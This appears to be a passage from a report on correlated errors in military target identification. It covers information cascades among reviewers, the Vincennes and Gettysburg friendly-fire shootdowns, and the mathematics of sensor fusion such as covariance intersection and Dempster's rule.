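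Results for images are somewhat more encouraging. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had already tried to identify. On their measure of shared errors, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance, pairs of people averaged 0.489. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 shared fewer errors with people than people shared with each other, with a median of 78 per cent of the human level. The other four matched the human level. On this task, most of the 34 would have been a more independent check on a person than a colleague would.

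*LAION-C* (2025) reports similar scores of 0.15 to 0.45 for people and models on distorted images. People and models may be less independent than they appear, because *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found evidence that differences in accuracy partly explained low scores in earlier research. None of these tests used radar tracks or military targets.

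The overlap between human and AI errors also varies greatly from task to task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people and AI made almost entirely different errors on a deception-detection task called Hidden Agenda. When two judges are almost never wrong together, their agreement is very strong evidence. A correlation between errors measured on one task may therefore not hold for another.

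### A chain of approvals

A proposed target may pass through several reviewers, each of whom knows that the previous one approved it. Suppose a machine proposes targets to four reviewers, any of whom can reject one. Half of the objects the machine examines are hostile, and the machine and each reviewer, judging alone, would be right 90 per cent of the time. A reviewer approves a target that is more likely hostile than not, and follows their own reading if the odds are even. The review then goes like this:

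1. The machine labels the object hostile, which makes the odds 9 to 1.
2. The first reviewer looks. A reading of "harmless" would make the odds even, so the reviewer would reject the target. A reading of "hostile" makes the odds 81 to 1, and the reviewer approves.
3. The second reviewer knows this. Even with a reading of "harmless", the odds are still 9 to 1 (81 ÷ 9), so the second reviewer approves whatever the reading.
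4. The third reviewer realises that the second would have approved anyway and learns nothing from that approval. The odds before the third reviewer looks are still 81 to 1, so the third also approves whatever the reading, and so does the fourth.

Economists call this an information cascade, and developed the theory in the early 1990s. Each reviewer acts reasonably, but the last three have no effect on the outcome. The chain approves 1 per cent of harmless objects, the same as the machine and one reviewer would. If all five had judged alone and a strike had required unanimity, they would have approved 1 in 100,000. But they would also have missed more hostile objects, since five independent judges would all recognise one only 59 per cent of the time, while the cascade approves 81 per cent of them.

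If the first reviewer copies the machine half the time, the chain approves 5.5 per cent of harmless objects. The later reviewers still stop none of these, even if they know about the copying, because a later reviewer's own reading of "harmless" would only reduce the odds that the object is hostile from 15.5 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. A commander who treated the five "hostile" verdicts as independent would calculate a combined likelihood ratio of 59,049 (9 to the power 5), when the true figure is 15.5.

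A reviewer with much stronger evidence can break the cascade. If a pilot's sighting is a hundred times more likely when the object is harmless than when it is hostile, it outweighs odds of 81 to 1 that the object is hostile. Weaker evidence can also break the cascade if reviewers pass on what they saw as well as what they decided. In the example, if the second and third reviewers both read the object as harmless and the third knew of the second's reading, the odds would be even and the third would reject the target.

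The theory assumes that everyone is answering the same question, but reviewers often answer different ones. A military lawyer may take the identification as given and consider only whether striking such a target would be lawful. The lawyer's approval is then no evidence about what the building is, though an officer who sees the signature may think it confirms the identification.

Reviewers who meet as a group may also hide their doubts to avoid breaking the group's agreement. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term groupthink for this in the 1970s. These reviewers may still believe their own reading, unlike reviewers in a cascade, who conclude that theirs is probably wrong. An AI recommendation could make groupthink worse if everyone sees it before the discussion, because a doubter then has to contradict the machine as well as their colleagues.

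Commanders might instead use the software to argue against the group's preferred answer. This could make it easier for people to speak up, but the software may still make the same mistakes they do. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested instructions meant to make language models' forecasting errors differ from people's, including instructions to reason as a contrarian. The models' errors remained positively correlated with people's in every case but one.

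### Why each reviewer may check less

Reviewers may also put less effort into checking because they expect others to check. In the earlier example, the aid was wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a two-minute check that caught 90 per cent of its errors saved a lone operator nine minutes on average.

If a second reviewer would catch 90 per cent of the errors the first one missed, the first reviewer's check prevents only a tenth as much harm. It then saves 0.9 minutes, less than the two minutes it takes. The second reviewer can also conclude that checking isn't worth the time, because if the first has checked, only about 0.5 per cent of the labels are still wrong.

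If both reviewers know which of them is checking, 5 of the 50 errors in 1,000 labels get through, the same as with a single reviewer. If each assumes the other is checking, all 50 get through. Both reviewers still sign every label, so the officer who receives the list sees more approval than one careful operator could have given.

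## How a wrong identification survives in a crew when corrections fail

Reviewers who each leave the checking to someone else may never notice a wrong label. But two American cruisers fired on wrong targets even though people aboard had noticed the error or had the correct information on a screen in front of them. The *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter on 22 December 2024 and nearly hit another.

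### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz that morning, and its commander, Captain Rogers, had reason to expect an air attack as well. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

Iran Air 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47 Greenwich time, 27 minutes late. The table follows the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), in which Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with Aegis data tapes. The frigate *Sides*, about 18 nautical miles to the east, tracked the same aircraft.

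| Time | Aegis data | *Vincennes* crew | *Sides* crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 900 feet, above the runway; IFF Mode III, code 6760 | Label the track "unknown, assumed enemy" | |
| 06:48 | 2,500 feet | Check the airline schedule | Detect the aircraft |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet; still only Mode III | Announce a possible F-14 and add "F-14" to the large display | See it climb to 5,000 feet |
| 06:51 | 7,000 to 8,500 feet | An officer tells Rogers "possible COMAIR", a commercial aircraft | Operators judge it a flight carrying pilgrims |
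| 06:52 | 8,400 to 10,000 feet | Rogers lets it come within 20 miles without firing | See it still climbing |
| 06:53 | 10,500 to 12,000 feet | After 06:53:45, an operator reports a descent | Some shout about a commercial aircraft; the captain sees no threat |
| 06:54:05 | About 12,500 feet, climbing | Rogers turns the firing key | |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet | The first missile hits | |

The airliner climbed the whole way, stayed inside its air corridor and sent only the Mode III code that the control tower had assigned. Military aircraft can send Mode III codes too, and an attacker might use an airway as cover, so neither the code nor the route proved that the aircraft was civilian. The steady climb was better evidence, but the crew got that wrong just before firing.

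### How the airliner became an F-14

Local instructions required ships to label every track coming out of Iran "assumed enemy", so the label was not evidence about this aircraft. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, later called for a correction to those instructions.

The F-14 label began at a console that was easy to misuse. To query a transponder, the identification supervisor selected a track and set a range gate, the span of distances from which the console accepted replies. The gate stayed in place until he moved it by hand. According to the Department of Defense, he selected the airliner as it departed Bandar Abbas and left the gate there for almost 90 seconds. A reply then appeared in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric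 conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

The console had therefore displayed a genuine reply beside the wrong aircraft. The main Aegis computer, which attached a reply to a track only if the two matched, never recorded Mode II for the airliner. Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but still believed it was an F-14. His belief was plausible, since a fighter can switch off its military reply. But the supervisor seems to have relied on one machine reading without comparing it with another, and the coordinator continued to trust that reading after his own query did not reproduce it. These errors come close to Jovchevski and colleagues' weak and strong forms of automation bias.

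Several crew members also believed that the ship's signals-intelligence room had reported F-14s. The staff there denied making such a report, though Fogarty thought they probably had. Someone who believed both reports had two apparently separate reasons to expect a fighter, but one was a misplaced reply and the other may have been a rumour.

The label then spread beyond the ship. The commander of the joint task force agreed that Rogers could fire if warnings failed, but had no time to verify the identification, so his approval added no evidence about the aircraft. When the coordinator told the carrier *Forrestal* about the F-14, the reply was that the carrier held the track, which could have sounded like confirmation. But the carrier may only have been seeing the track that the cruiser shared over the data link, because *Forrestal*'s radar aircraft never detected the airliner with its own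 sensors.

### How a climbing aircraft became a diving one

Rogers received correct information about the aircraft's height until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then announced over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, and by the end he was shouting. Some 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

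The Department of Defense offers two explanations. One is that the coordinator confused range with altitude, or gave only ranges and his listeners took them for altitudes. The numbers fit this explanation well. Crist put the reported descent at 1,000 feet per mile, which is what people would calculate if they heard "eleven, ten, nine" and took miles for thousands of feet. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but it was at 12,950 feet.

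Navy medical officers offered the other explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress may unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. Both explanations could be true, because someone who expects a dive is more likely to hear an ambiguous number as a sign of one.

Three other crew members supported the report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached this conclusion independently. Some also remembered the aircraft approaching at 7,800 feet. The airliner passed that height only as it fell, about half a minute after the first missile hit. Their memories of the approach probably included what they saw on the screen afterwards.

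Meanwhile, the ship's radio warnings to the aircraft had described it as climbing, giving its height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats also had an altitude readout in front of him, but he relied on the operators and told investigators he had "no reason to doubt them".

Crist thought that a quick look at the readout would have exposed the error. It showed an altitude above 12,000 feet, which was too high for an aircraft that had been at 11,000 a few miles earlier and was now supposed to be diving. A glance could not show a trend, because the readout gave a single number that rose by only about 260 feet in ten seconds. The large displays that Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time.

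Rogers had also rearranged his watch team before the battle. He moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and left a less experienced officer in the role that normally involved checking such reports. In Crist's view, this removed a double check. The coordinator thought the less experienced officer was weak and began to lead the air team himself, so nobody was well placed to question him.

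### A reused track number

Later accounts give a different source for the supposed dive. *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474, while *Sides* numbered it 4131. Their data link matched the two numbers to one aircraft, and Aegis kept 4131. About three minutes later, HMS *Manchester* joined the link and reported a friendly jet as 4474, more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked for an update on track 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the jet that now had that number, but if Rogers was using the old number for the aircraft he meant, the answer was about the wrong aircraft.

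The Department of Defense concluded in 1988 that no track crossover had occurred, meaning that the number 4131 never belonged to two aircraft at once. The exchange about 4474 could still have happened if somebody asked for the old number. The tapes give this some support, since they show that an operator on *Vincennes* selected track 4474 for five seconds at about 06:52, when the jet was flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 knots, although it never exceeded 385 before the missile hit.

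The timing supports this theory less well. Track 4474 disappeared from the system about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, by 06:53:40 at the latest. The coordinator's repeated reports of a descent began after that. The reused number could explain the high speed and an earlier report of a descent that one operator placed between 25 and 20 miles. It does not explain well what the coordinator was shouting at 11 miles, which fits better with a confusion of range and altitude.

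### Did the crew reject a correct machine?

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information. This makes the case look like algorithm aversion.

No one on *Vincennes* is known to have read the correct altitude, judged the computer wrong and overruled it. Rogers's adviser told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. He trusted colleagues to read the machine for him, and they had misread it. The F-14 label came from a console that presented its data misleadingly. The more likely explanation is that a confusing display started the error and the crew's expectations completed it. The supervisor already believed what his console showed him, so more faith in computers would not have helped him.

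It is less clear whether a correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely, arguing in his comments for the Department of Defense that the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact from a military airfield, closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings, and that it could have attacked from 13,000 feet. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers had let the aircraft come inside 20 miles without firing, and he fired soon after hearing that it was diving, which supports Crist. But the aircraft was also approaching 10 miles, where the ship's defences became less effective, so he might have fired then anyway.

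The ignored warnings were weaker evidence than they seemed. The pilot was busy with take-off and talking to two control centres, so he probably was not listening to the distress frequency. On the military frequency, *Vincennes* first addressed an unidentified Iranian aircraft, but later addressed an Iranian fighter and, in one warning, an "Iranian F-14". Even if an airline pilot could have heard those later warnings, he would have had no reason to think they were meant for him.

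### The people who suspected an airliner

Two to three minutes before the launch, an officer who had been watching the aircraft climb slowly stood up and told Rogers and the air-threat adviser "possible COMAIR." Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Crowe found that nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label, and it stayed on the display.

On *Sides*, an operator read a Mode III code and an altitude of 7,000 feet and concluded that the aircraft was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. A colleague testified that they had both told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, but that officer did not recall hearing it.

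The captain of *Sides*, David Carlson, could have radioed *Vincennes* himself. The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that he judged the aircraft to be an airliner but did not say so because he assumed that Aegis gave *Vincennes* a better picture. It did, but he wrongly assumed that the people using Aegis had understood what it showed.

It is less clear from the 1988 evidence what Carlson could have told the *Vincennes* crew. According to the Department of Defense, he considered the track no threat, partly because it would not pass close to *Sides* and partly because an F-14 had limited ability to attack ships. He may therefore still have thought it could be a fighter. In the U.S. Naval Institute's 1993 case study, the pieces "fell into place" for him only as the wreckage came down. Telling *Vincennes* that the track was "probably harmless to us" would have helped much less than passing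 on his operators' report of a civil code and a steady climb.

The wrong identification also persisted after the shooting. At 07:19, *Vincennes* reported that it had shot down an F-14. More than seven hours later, the joint task force was still reporting a probable F-14, while noting that an airliner was overdue in Dubai. The cruiser's written report described a descending aircraft at 7,800 feet and 445 knots. Crowe then told the public that the aircraft had been diving and outside its corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared his claims with Fogarty's findings. Several witnesses agreed that the aircraft had dived, and investigators needed the tapes to establish that it had not.

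### The *Gettysburg* and the jets coming home

The crew of the *Gettysburg* had more reason to expect friendly aircraft, because the jets came from their own carrier, the *Harry S. Truman*. The cruiser was responsible for the carrier strike group's air defence but had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the Navy had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. *Gettysburg* took no part in planning that night's strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

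Air Force Times reconstructs the evening from the Navy's investigation. The carrier launched its strikes at about 5 p.m. From about 6 until just after 9, *Gettysburg* was without Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders switched some strike jets to defending the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors about it.

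The watch in the cruiser's combat information center was changing as the jets returned. The crew had to reduce radar coverage because a helicopter was landing on the ship, and the radar on the strike group's surveillance aircraft had also developed a fault. Observers on *Gettysburg* believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s still in the air appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

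The ship fired at both jets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The crew of the leading jet watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers pulled them from the sea. The crew of the other jet saw the explosion and then another missile coming. They accelerated and, according to Business Insider, sent several mayday calls. They felt the aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. *Gettysburg* had also targeted another friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

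### A fault that the watch did not know about

The cruiser's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. Sometimes it displayed old replies, and sometimes it failed to display encrypted replies or match them with the radar tracks ships shared. Investigators, quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that the crew had not properly reported these failures up the chain of command. The people on duty when the ship fired did not know the IFF was down.

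A fault in the ship's own IFF equipment changes what the crew can infer from a missing reply. Suppose 1 unknown contact in 10 is a missile and the rest are friendly jets, that missiles never answer an IFF query, and that 95 per cent of jets do when the equipment works. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a jet, and it raises the chance of a missile from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent. If the equipment has failed, the crew get no reply from either, so the chance stays at 10 per cent. A crew who thought there was a 30 per cent chance of such a fault would put the chance of a missile at about 25 per cent, so even a vague warning from the previous watch could have made them hesitate.

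A watch handover can easily lose the reasons for doubting a label. The incoming operator sees the labels on the screen, but those reasons may exist only in the outgoing operator's memory. The published accounts do not establish exactly what the outgoing watch said that night. The failures had gone on for weeks, so one bad handover is too narrow an explanation. A clear report of the fault on an earlier day could have protected every later watch.

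Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The system had failed to identify the jets as friendly, though it had not labelled them hostile, and the crew treated the missing identification as meaningful. This fits the part of automation bias that concerns what a system fails to report. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' test, though, an operator who did not know about the fault was misinformed rather than biased, unless other evidence was within reach. The Washington Times (2025) mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets, but the investigators were judging the information available to the captain and across the strike group, and one operator may not have been able to see all of it.

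### What "forceful backup" means

In the Navy, "forceful backup" means that crew members actively correct one another, even when a junior sailor must contradict an officer. A quiet remark is not enough if nobody acts on it. The term also covers correction by senior officers. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain now at the research organisation RAND, said in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* that superior officers must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous.

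The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not provide forceful backup. They blamed poor cohesion between the commanders and their staffs, and too little training together. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists the lack of such backup on the cruiser among the causes. People who have worked together for only seven days in six weeks find it harder to contradict each other firmly, because neither knows how reliable the other is.

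The finding about time is convincing for the hours before the launch, when people could have reported the IFF fault or told the cruiser which jets were still out, but less so for the last minutes. At 11:25, the strike group's legal officer noticed blue tracks, the colour for friendly aircraft, where the display had shown a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship long before then, and only an order arriving within about a minute could have stopped the one fired at the second jet.

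The investigators still thought that the admiral commanding the strike group should have prevented that shot. The War Zone reports that *Gettysburg*'s crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. These are different problems, because speaking up doesn't help if the listener can't hear the warning over other voices in the headset. Training sailors to be more assertive could make warnings harder to hear if more of them talk at once on the same circuit.

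### Three fighters over Kuwait

Little can be said about a case before investigators publish such details. For example, at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences and described the shooting as a mistake, but did not specify whether the fire came from the ground or from another aircraft.

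By the next day, suspicion had moved to a fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the case who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. The investigation was still open, and it was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. Kuwaiti forces were on edge after an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before.

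A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that allied pilots are supposed to query an unknown aircraft by IFF and identify it by sight if it does not answer. Because everyone survived, he thought heat-seeking missiles with small warheads had probably hit the F-15Es from behind. If so, the Kuwaiti pilot may have been close enough to recognise them in daylight. If one pilot shot down all three, somebody might also have been able to tell him to stop after the first or second shootdown. But these are guesses, and the early reports do not show whether the wrong identification came from a machine, a controller or the pilot himself.

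### Why the labels outlasted the corrections

On both cruisers, someone had information that could have prevented the shooting, and some of them had it well before the launch:

| Who had the information | How long before the launch | How it could have reached the captain | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* officer who suspected an airliner | 2 to 3 minutes | By voice, across the room | Nobody changed the label or checked further |
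| *Sides* operators who read the civil code | 2 to 3 minutes | Through their officers, then by radio | The weapons officer did not recall the report |
| Adviser with the altitude readout | Up to 30 seconds after the first report of a dive | By voice, from the next seat | He did not look |
| *Gettysburg* crew who knew of the IFF faults | Days or weeks | Through fault reports and watch handovers | The watch on duty did not know |
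| Strike group's legal officer | About the time of the launch | Through the battle watch captain | No cease-fire order for almost five minutes |

The corrections therefore failed only partly because they came too late. An officer told Rogers in time that the aircraft was a "possible" airliner, but he said it only once, while "F-14" was written on the large display for everyone to see. Anyone who looked up a minute later would have seen the label but no sign of the doubt. The officer might have done better to report what he had seen, that the aircraft was climbing, because Rogers could then have asked someone to check its altitude.

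The people with the information also tended to think that someone else knew more. Carlson deferred to a ship with a better radar, and Rogers's adviser deferred to the operators at the consoles. Such deference is usually sensible, because the other ship's crew or the specialist generally knows more. It fails when each person treats the other's silence as agreement, as the crew of *Vincennes* could have done when no objection came from *Sides*.

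Crews had a set procedure for reporting a threat over communication circuits, getting permission to fire and turning a firing key. To raise a doubt, someone had to be willing to interrupt that procedure. On *Vincennes*, the officer at the weapons console pressed several buttons in the wrong order, and the system repeatedly prompted him to select a weapon. The prompts delayed him for a few seconds, but they concerned only how to fire. No step required anyone to compare "F-14, descending" with the transponder code and altitude that the same computer had recorded.

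The Navy judged the two captains differently. Crowe wrote in 1988 that a captain in battle has to rely on his team and cannot double-check every report, and the inquiry found that Rogers had acted prudently. The *Gettysburg* investigators called their captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", partly because he could have learned beforehand that his equipment was faulty and his watch team poorly prepared. The later standard makes more sense for errors of this kind, because a captain who cannot verify everything in the last minute can still find out days earlier which instruments are unreliable and whether his crew will interrupt him.

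## How sensor fusion removes some identification errors and multiplies others

Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors or databases into one estimate of what an object is and where it is. It automates the kind of comparison that nobody on the *Vincennes* made between the F-14 label and the computer's own data. Fusion can expose a mistake that one sensor would make alone, but it can also make one mistaken report look like several that agree.

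### What a different kind of sensor adds

A radar measures distance well, but chaff, the reflective strips aircraft drop as decoys, can produce a return that looks like an aircraft's. An infrared camera barely registers chaff, but cloud can block its view, and a single camera gives direction but not distance. A receiver that picks up radar emissions can sometimes identify the type of aircraft if the aircraft's radar is on. These sensors fail for different reasons, so the same mistake seldom affects all of them.

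Suppose 1 contact in 100 is hostile, and each sensor's "hostile" report has a likelihood ratio of 9. One report raises the chance that the contact is hostile from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. If the sensors' errors are independent, their ratios multiply, so two reports have a combined ratio of 81 and raise the chance to about 45 per cent. Three reports have a combined ratio of 729 and raise it to about 88 per cent. A second radar using the same classification rules would add much less, as the two Patriot batteries showed in 2003.

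*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that adding a noisier sensor can still help, though more modestly, because it may measure something the others cannot or help detect faults. But different equipment can fail for the same reason. A power failure may disable both a jet's transponder and its radio, so a crew trying to identify the jet should not count the lack of a reply on each as separate evidence.

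Suppose only one sensor has reported, but its report reaches a ship twice, once directly and once through another ship. The chance that the contact is hostile is still about 8 per cent. If the software treats the two messages as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds by 9 twice and puts the chance at 45 per cent. If failing to fire on a hostile contact is ten times worse than firing on a harmless one, the crew should fire when the chance is above about 9 per cent, so counting the report twice changes the decision from holding fire to firing.

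Fusion involves five steps, each with a typical error:

| Step | Typical error | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Align the sensors in space and time | A radar's clock or stored heading is wrong | One aircraft appears as two |
| Decide which reports belong to one object | An IFF reply goes to the wrong aircraft | A friendly jet appears as unknown and its neighbour as friendly |
| Combine positions | The software treats related estimates as independent | A position that looks more exact than it is |
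| Combine identity evidence | The software discards the sources' disagreement | A confident label |
| Share the result | A report comes back to the ship that sent it and counts as new | A label that seems to have gained support |

### Lining up the sensors

Before software can compare two radars' reports, it has to convert them to the same coordinates and the same time. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers a kilometre in four seconds, so an unrecorded four-second delay misplaces it by that distance. A heading error of one degree misplaces an aircraft at a range of 100 kilometres by about 1.7 kilometres. If the positions the two radars report for the same aircraft differ by more than the software's limit, the software starts a second track. The crew then sees what looks like two aircraft flying side by side, perhaps with an IFF reply attached to only one of them.

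Comparing radars can also reveal such a fault. If one radar places every airliner one degree clockwise of where the other places it, the software can estimate the error and subtract it. This requires aircraft that both radars can detect, and the software must match the two radars' reports of each aircraft. Matching is fairly easy when the error is one degree. With an error of more than 100 degrees, like the one Iran reported for the launcher near Tehran, the software might match nothing and show each misplaced airliner as a new aircraft.

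### Deciding which reports belong together

The software predicts where each track should be by now and considers only reports that fall inside an area around that point, called the track's gate. The gate is larger when the prediction or the report is less certain. The simplest method then assigns each report to the nearest track.

Software that attaches an IFF reply to the nearest radar track can easily choose the wrong one. Two jets might be 100 kilometres from a ship and a kilometre apart, side by side as seen from the ship, with only one answering IFF. The ship's radar locates both jets exactly, but its IFF equipment measures the direction of a reply with a standard deviation of one degree, or about 1.7 kilometres at that distance. The software will attach the reply to the wrong jet about 39 per cent of the time. At 20 kilometres the error rate falls to about 8 per cent, but by then the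 crew has much less time to decide.

If the silent jet is hostile, this error makes an attack on it less likely and puts a friendly aircraft at risk. On the *Vincennes*, careful association prevented such an error in the main Aegis computer, but the supervisor's simpler console produced it.

Better methods consider all the possible pairings together, because one reply cannot come from two jets. Some keep several pairings open until later reports show which is right. Others divide each report among the nearby tracks according to how likely it is to belong to each. Dividing reports avoids committing to a wrong pairing, but it can pull the tracks of two close aircraft towards each other. Tracks can also swap when aircraft cross paths, and each label then follows the wrong aircraft.

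Software can also fail to join reports of the same aircraft, as Patriot did in CNA's account of the F/A-18 shot down in 2003. A wider gate would join more of these reports, but also more reports of different aircraft.

### Combining positions

Once the software has matched two position estimates, it averages them, giving more weight to the more precise one. If their errors are independent and their variances are *P*₁ and *P*₂, the variance *P* of the combined estimate is given by:

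*1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂*

Two estimates that each have a variance of 1 therefore combine into one with a variance of ½. If each had a standard deviation of 1 kilometre, the combined estimate would have a standard deviation of about 700 metres.

This improvement is real only if the errors are unrelated. Two ships may have built their tracks partly from the same radar report. Even if they used separate radars, both may have predicted that the aircraft would fly straight, and both will be wrong in the same direction when it turns. If the two errors are identical, averaging leaves the variance at 1.

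Each time the software counts the same report again, it understates the position error further. A report with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre, counted a hundred times, appears accurate to 100 metres. The software then draws a much smaller gate around the track. A correct report from another radar may fall outside this gate, and the software will then reject it or start a second track. Either way, understating the position error has caused an association error, and the other radar can no longer correct the original track.

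### Covariance intersection

Engineers often do not know how closely two estimates are related. The standard cautious method for this situation is covariance intersection, which *State Estimation* (2026) presents as the first solution to the problem. For two position estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂, it uses:

*P⁻¹ = wP₁⁻¹ + (1 − w)P₂⁻¹*

*x = P(wP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − w)P₂⁻¹x₂)*

Each *P* is a covariance matrix, a table of numbers showing how uncertain the estimate is in each direction and how those uncertainties are linked. Its inverse, *P*⁻¹, measures precision. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1.

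Ordinary fusion adds the precisions of two estimates in full. Covariance intersection gives them weights that add up to 1, so fusing two copies of the same estimate returns that estimate with no gain in precision. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates, each with a variance of 1. Covariance intersection leaves the variance at 1, where ordinary fusion would reduce it to ½.

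The software usually sets *w* to minimise the combined uncertainty. One radar might measure an aircraft's east–west position to within 1 kilometre but its north–south position only to within 10, while another radar has the opposite strengths. If their errors were independent, ordinary fusion would give about 1 kilometre in both directions. Covariance intersection, with *w* at ½, gives about 1.4 kilometres, so it is still useful when sensors have different strengths.

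Covariance intersection loses precision, but it provides a bound that ensures the method does not underestimate the error (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024, *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation*). This guarantee depends on the original estimates not understating their own uncertainty, and it assumes that both estimates concern the same object. If the software has joined reports from two different aircraft, covariance intersection will average them and give a position where there is no aircraft.

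The method's main drawback is that it is overly cautious. According to *State Estimation*, it treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot benefit from any independent information they contain. In air defence, that could leave a track too imprecise to guide an interceptor against a real missile. Cros and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by using what engineers know about how the errors are related. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* also gives this loss of precision as a reason to measure the correlation instead of only guarding against it.

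### Combining evidence about identity

Bayes' rule can combine evidence about identity if designers know how often each kind of object would produce each sensor reading, but often they do not. Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets a system leave some belief uncommitted. For each source, the system divides one unit of belief, called mass, among single labels, groups of labels and "don't know".

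A radar that measures a high speed might assign 0.8 to "fighter or missile" and 0.2 to "don't know". An infrared camera that detects a small heat source might assign 0.7 to "missile or drone" and 0.3 to "don't know". Dempster's rule multiplies these numbers, called masses, for each pair of statements and assigns the product to whatever the two statements have in common. "Fighter or missile" and "missile or drone" share only "missile", which receives 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Another 0.24 stays on "fighter or missile", 0.14 on "missile or drone", and 0.06 on "don't know". Combining the sensors therefore puts most of the mass on "missile", which neither sensor could have singled out alone.

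If two statements have nothing in common, such as "fighter" and "drone", the rule discards their product and scales up the rest so that the total is 1 again:

*m(A) = (sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) for every pair B and C that overlap exactly in A) ÷ (1 − K)*

*K* is the conflict, the sum of the discarded products. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) points out that the rule assumes independent and equally reliable sources. The rule can therefore double count evidence too. A source that assigns 0.6 to "missile" and 0.4 to "don't know" yields 0.84 for "missile" if the software counts it twice.

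### Zadeh's example

*Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy* gives the usual form of computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh's objection to Dempster's rule. One doctor puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a brain tumour, and another puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and it gets 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by the 0.0001 that remains. This gives a tumour a value of 1, or certainty, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

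The same can happen with an aircraft. Suppose a radar puts 0.9 on "friendly jet" and 0.1 on "missile", while an infrared camera puts 0.9 on "airliner" and 0.1 on "missile". Each source thinks the contact is probably harmless, but Dempster's rule makes it certainly a missile. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* and *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compare several rules on Zadeh's example with these masses. With aircraft labels added, their results are:

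| Rule | Mass on "missile" | Where the other mass goes |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | There is none, because the rule discards the conflict of 0.99 |
| Yager | 0.01 | 0.99 to "don't know" |
| Smets | 0.01 | 0.99 recorded as conflict |
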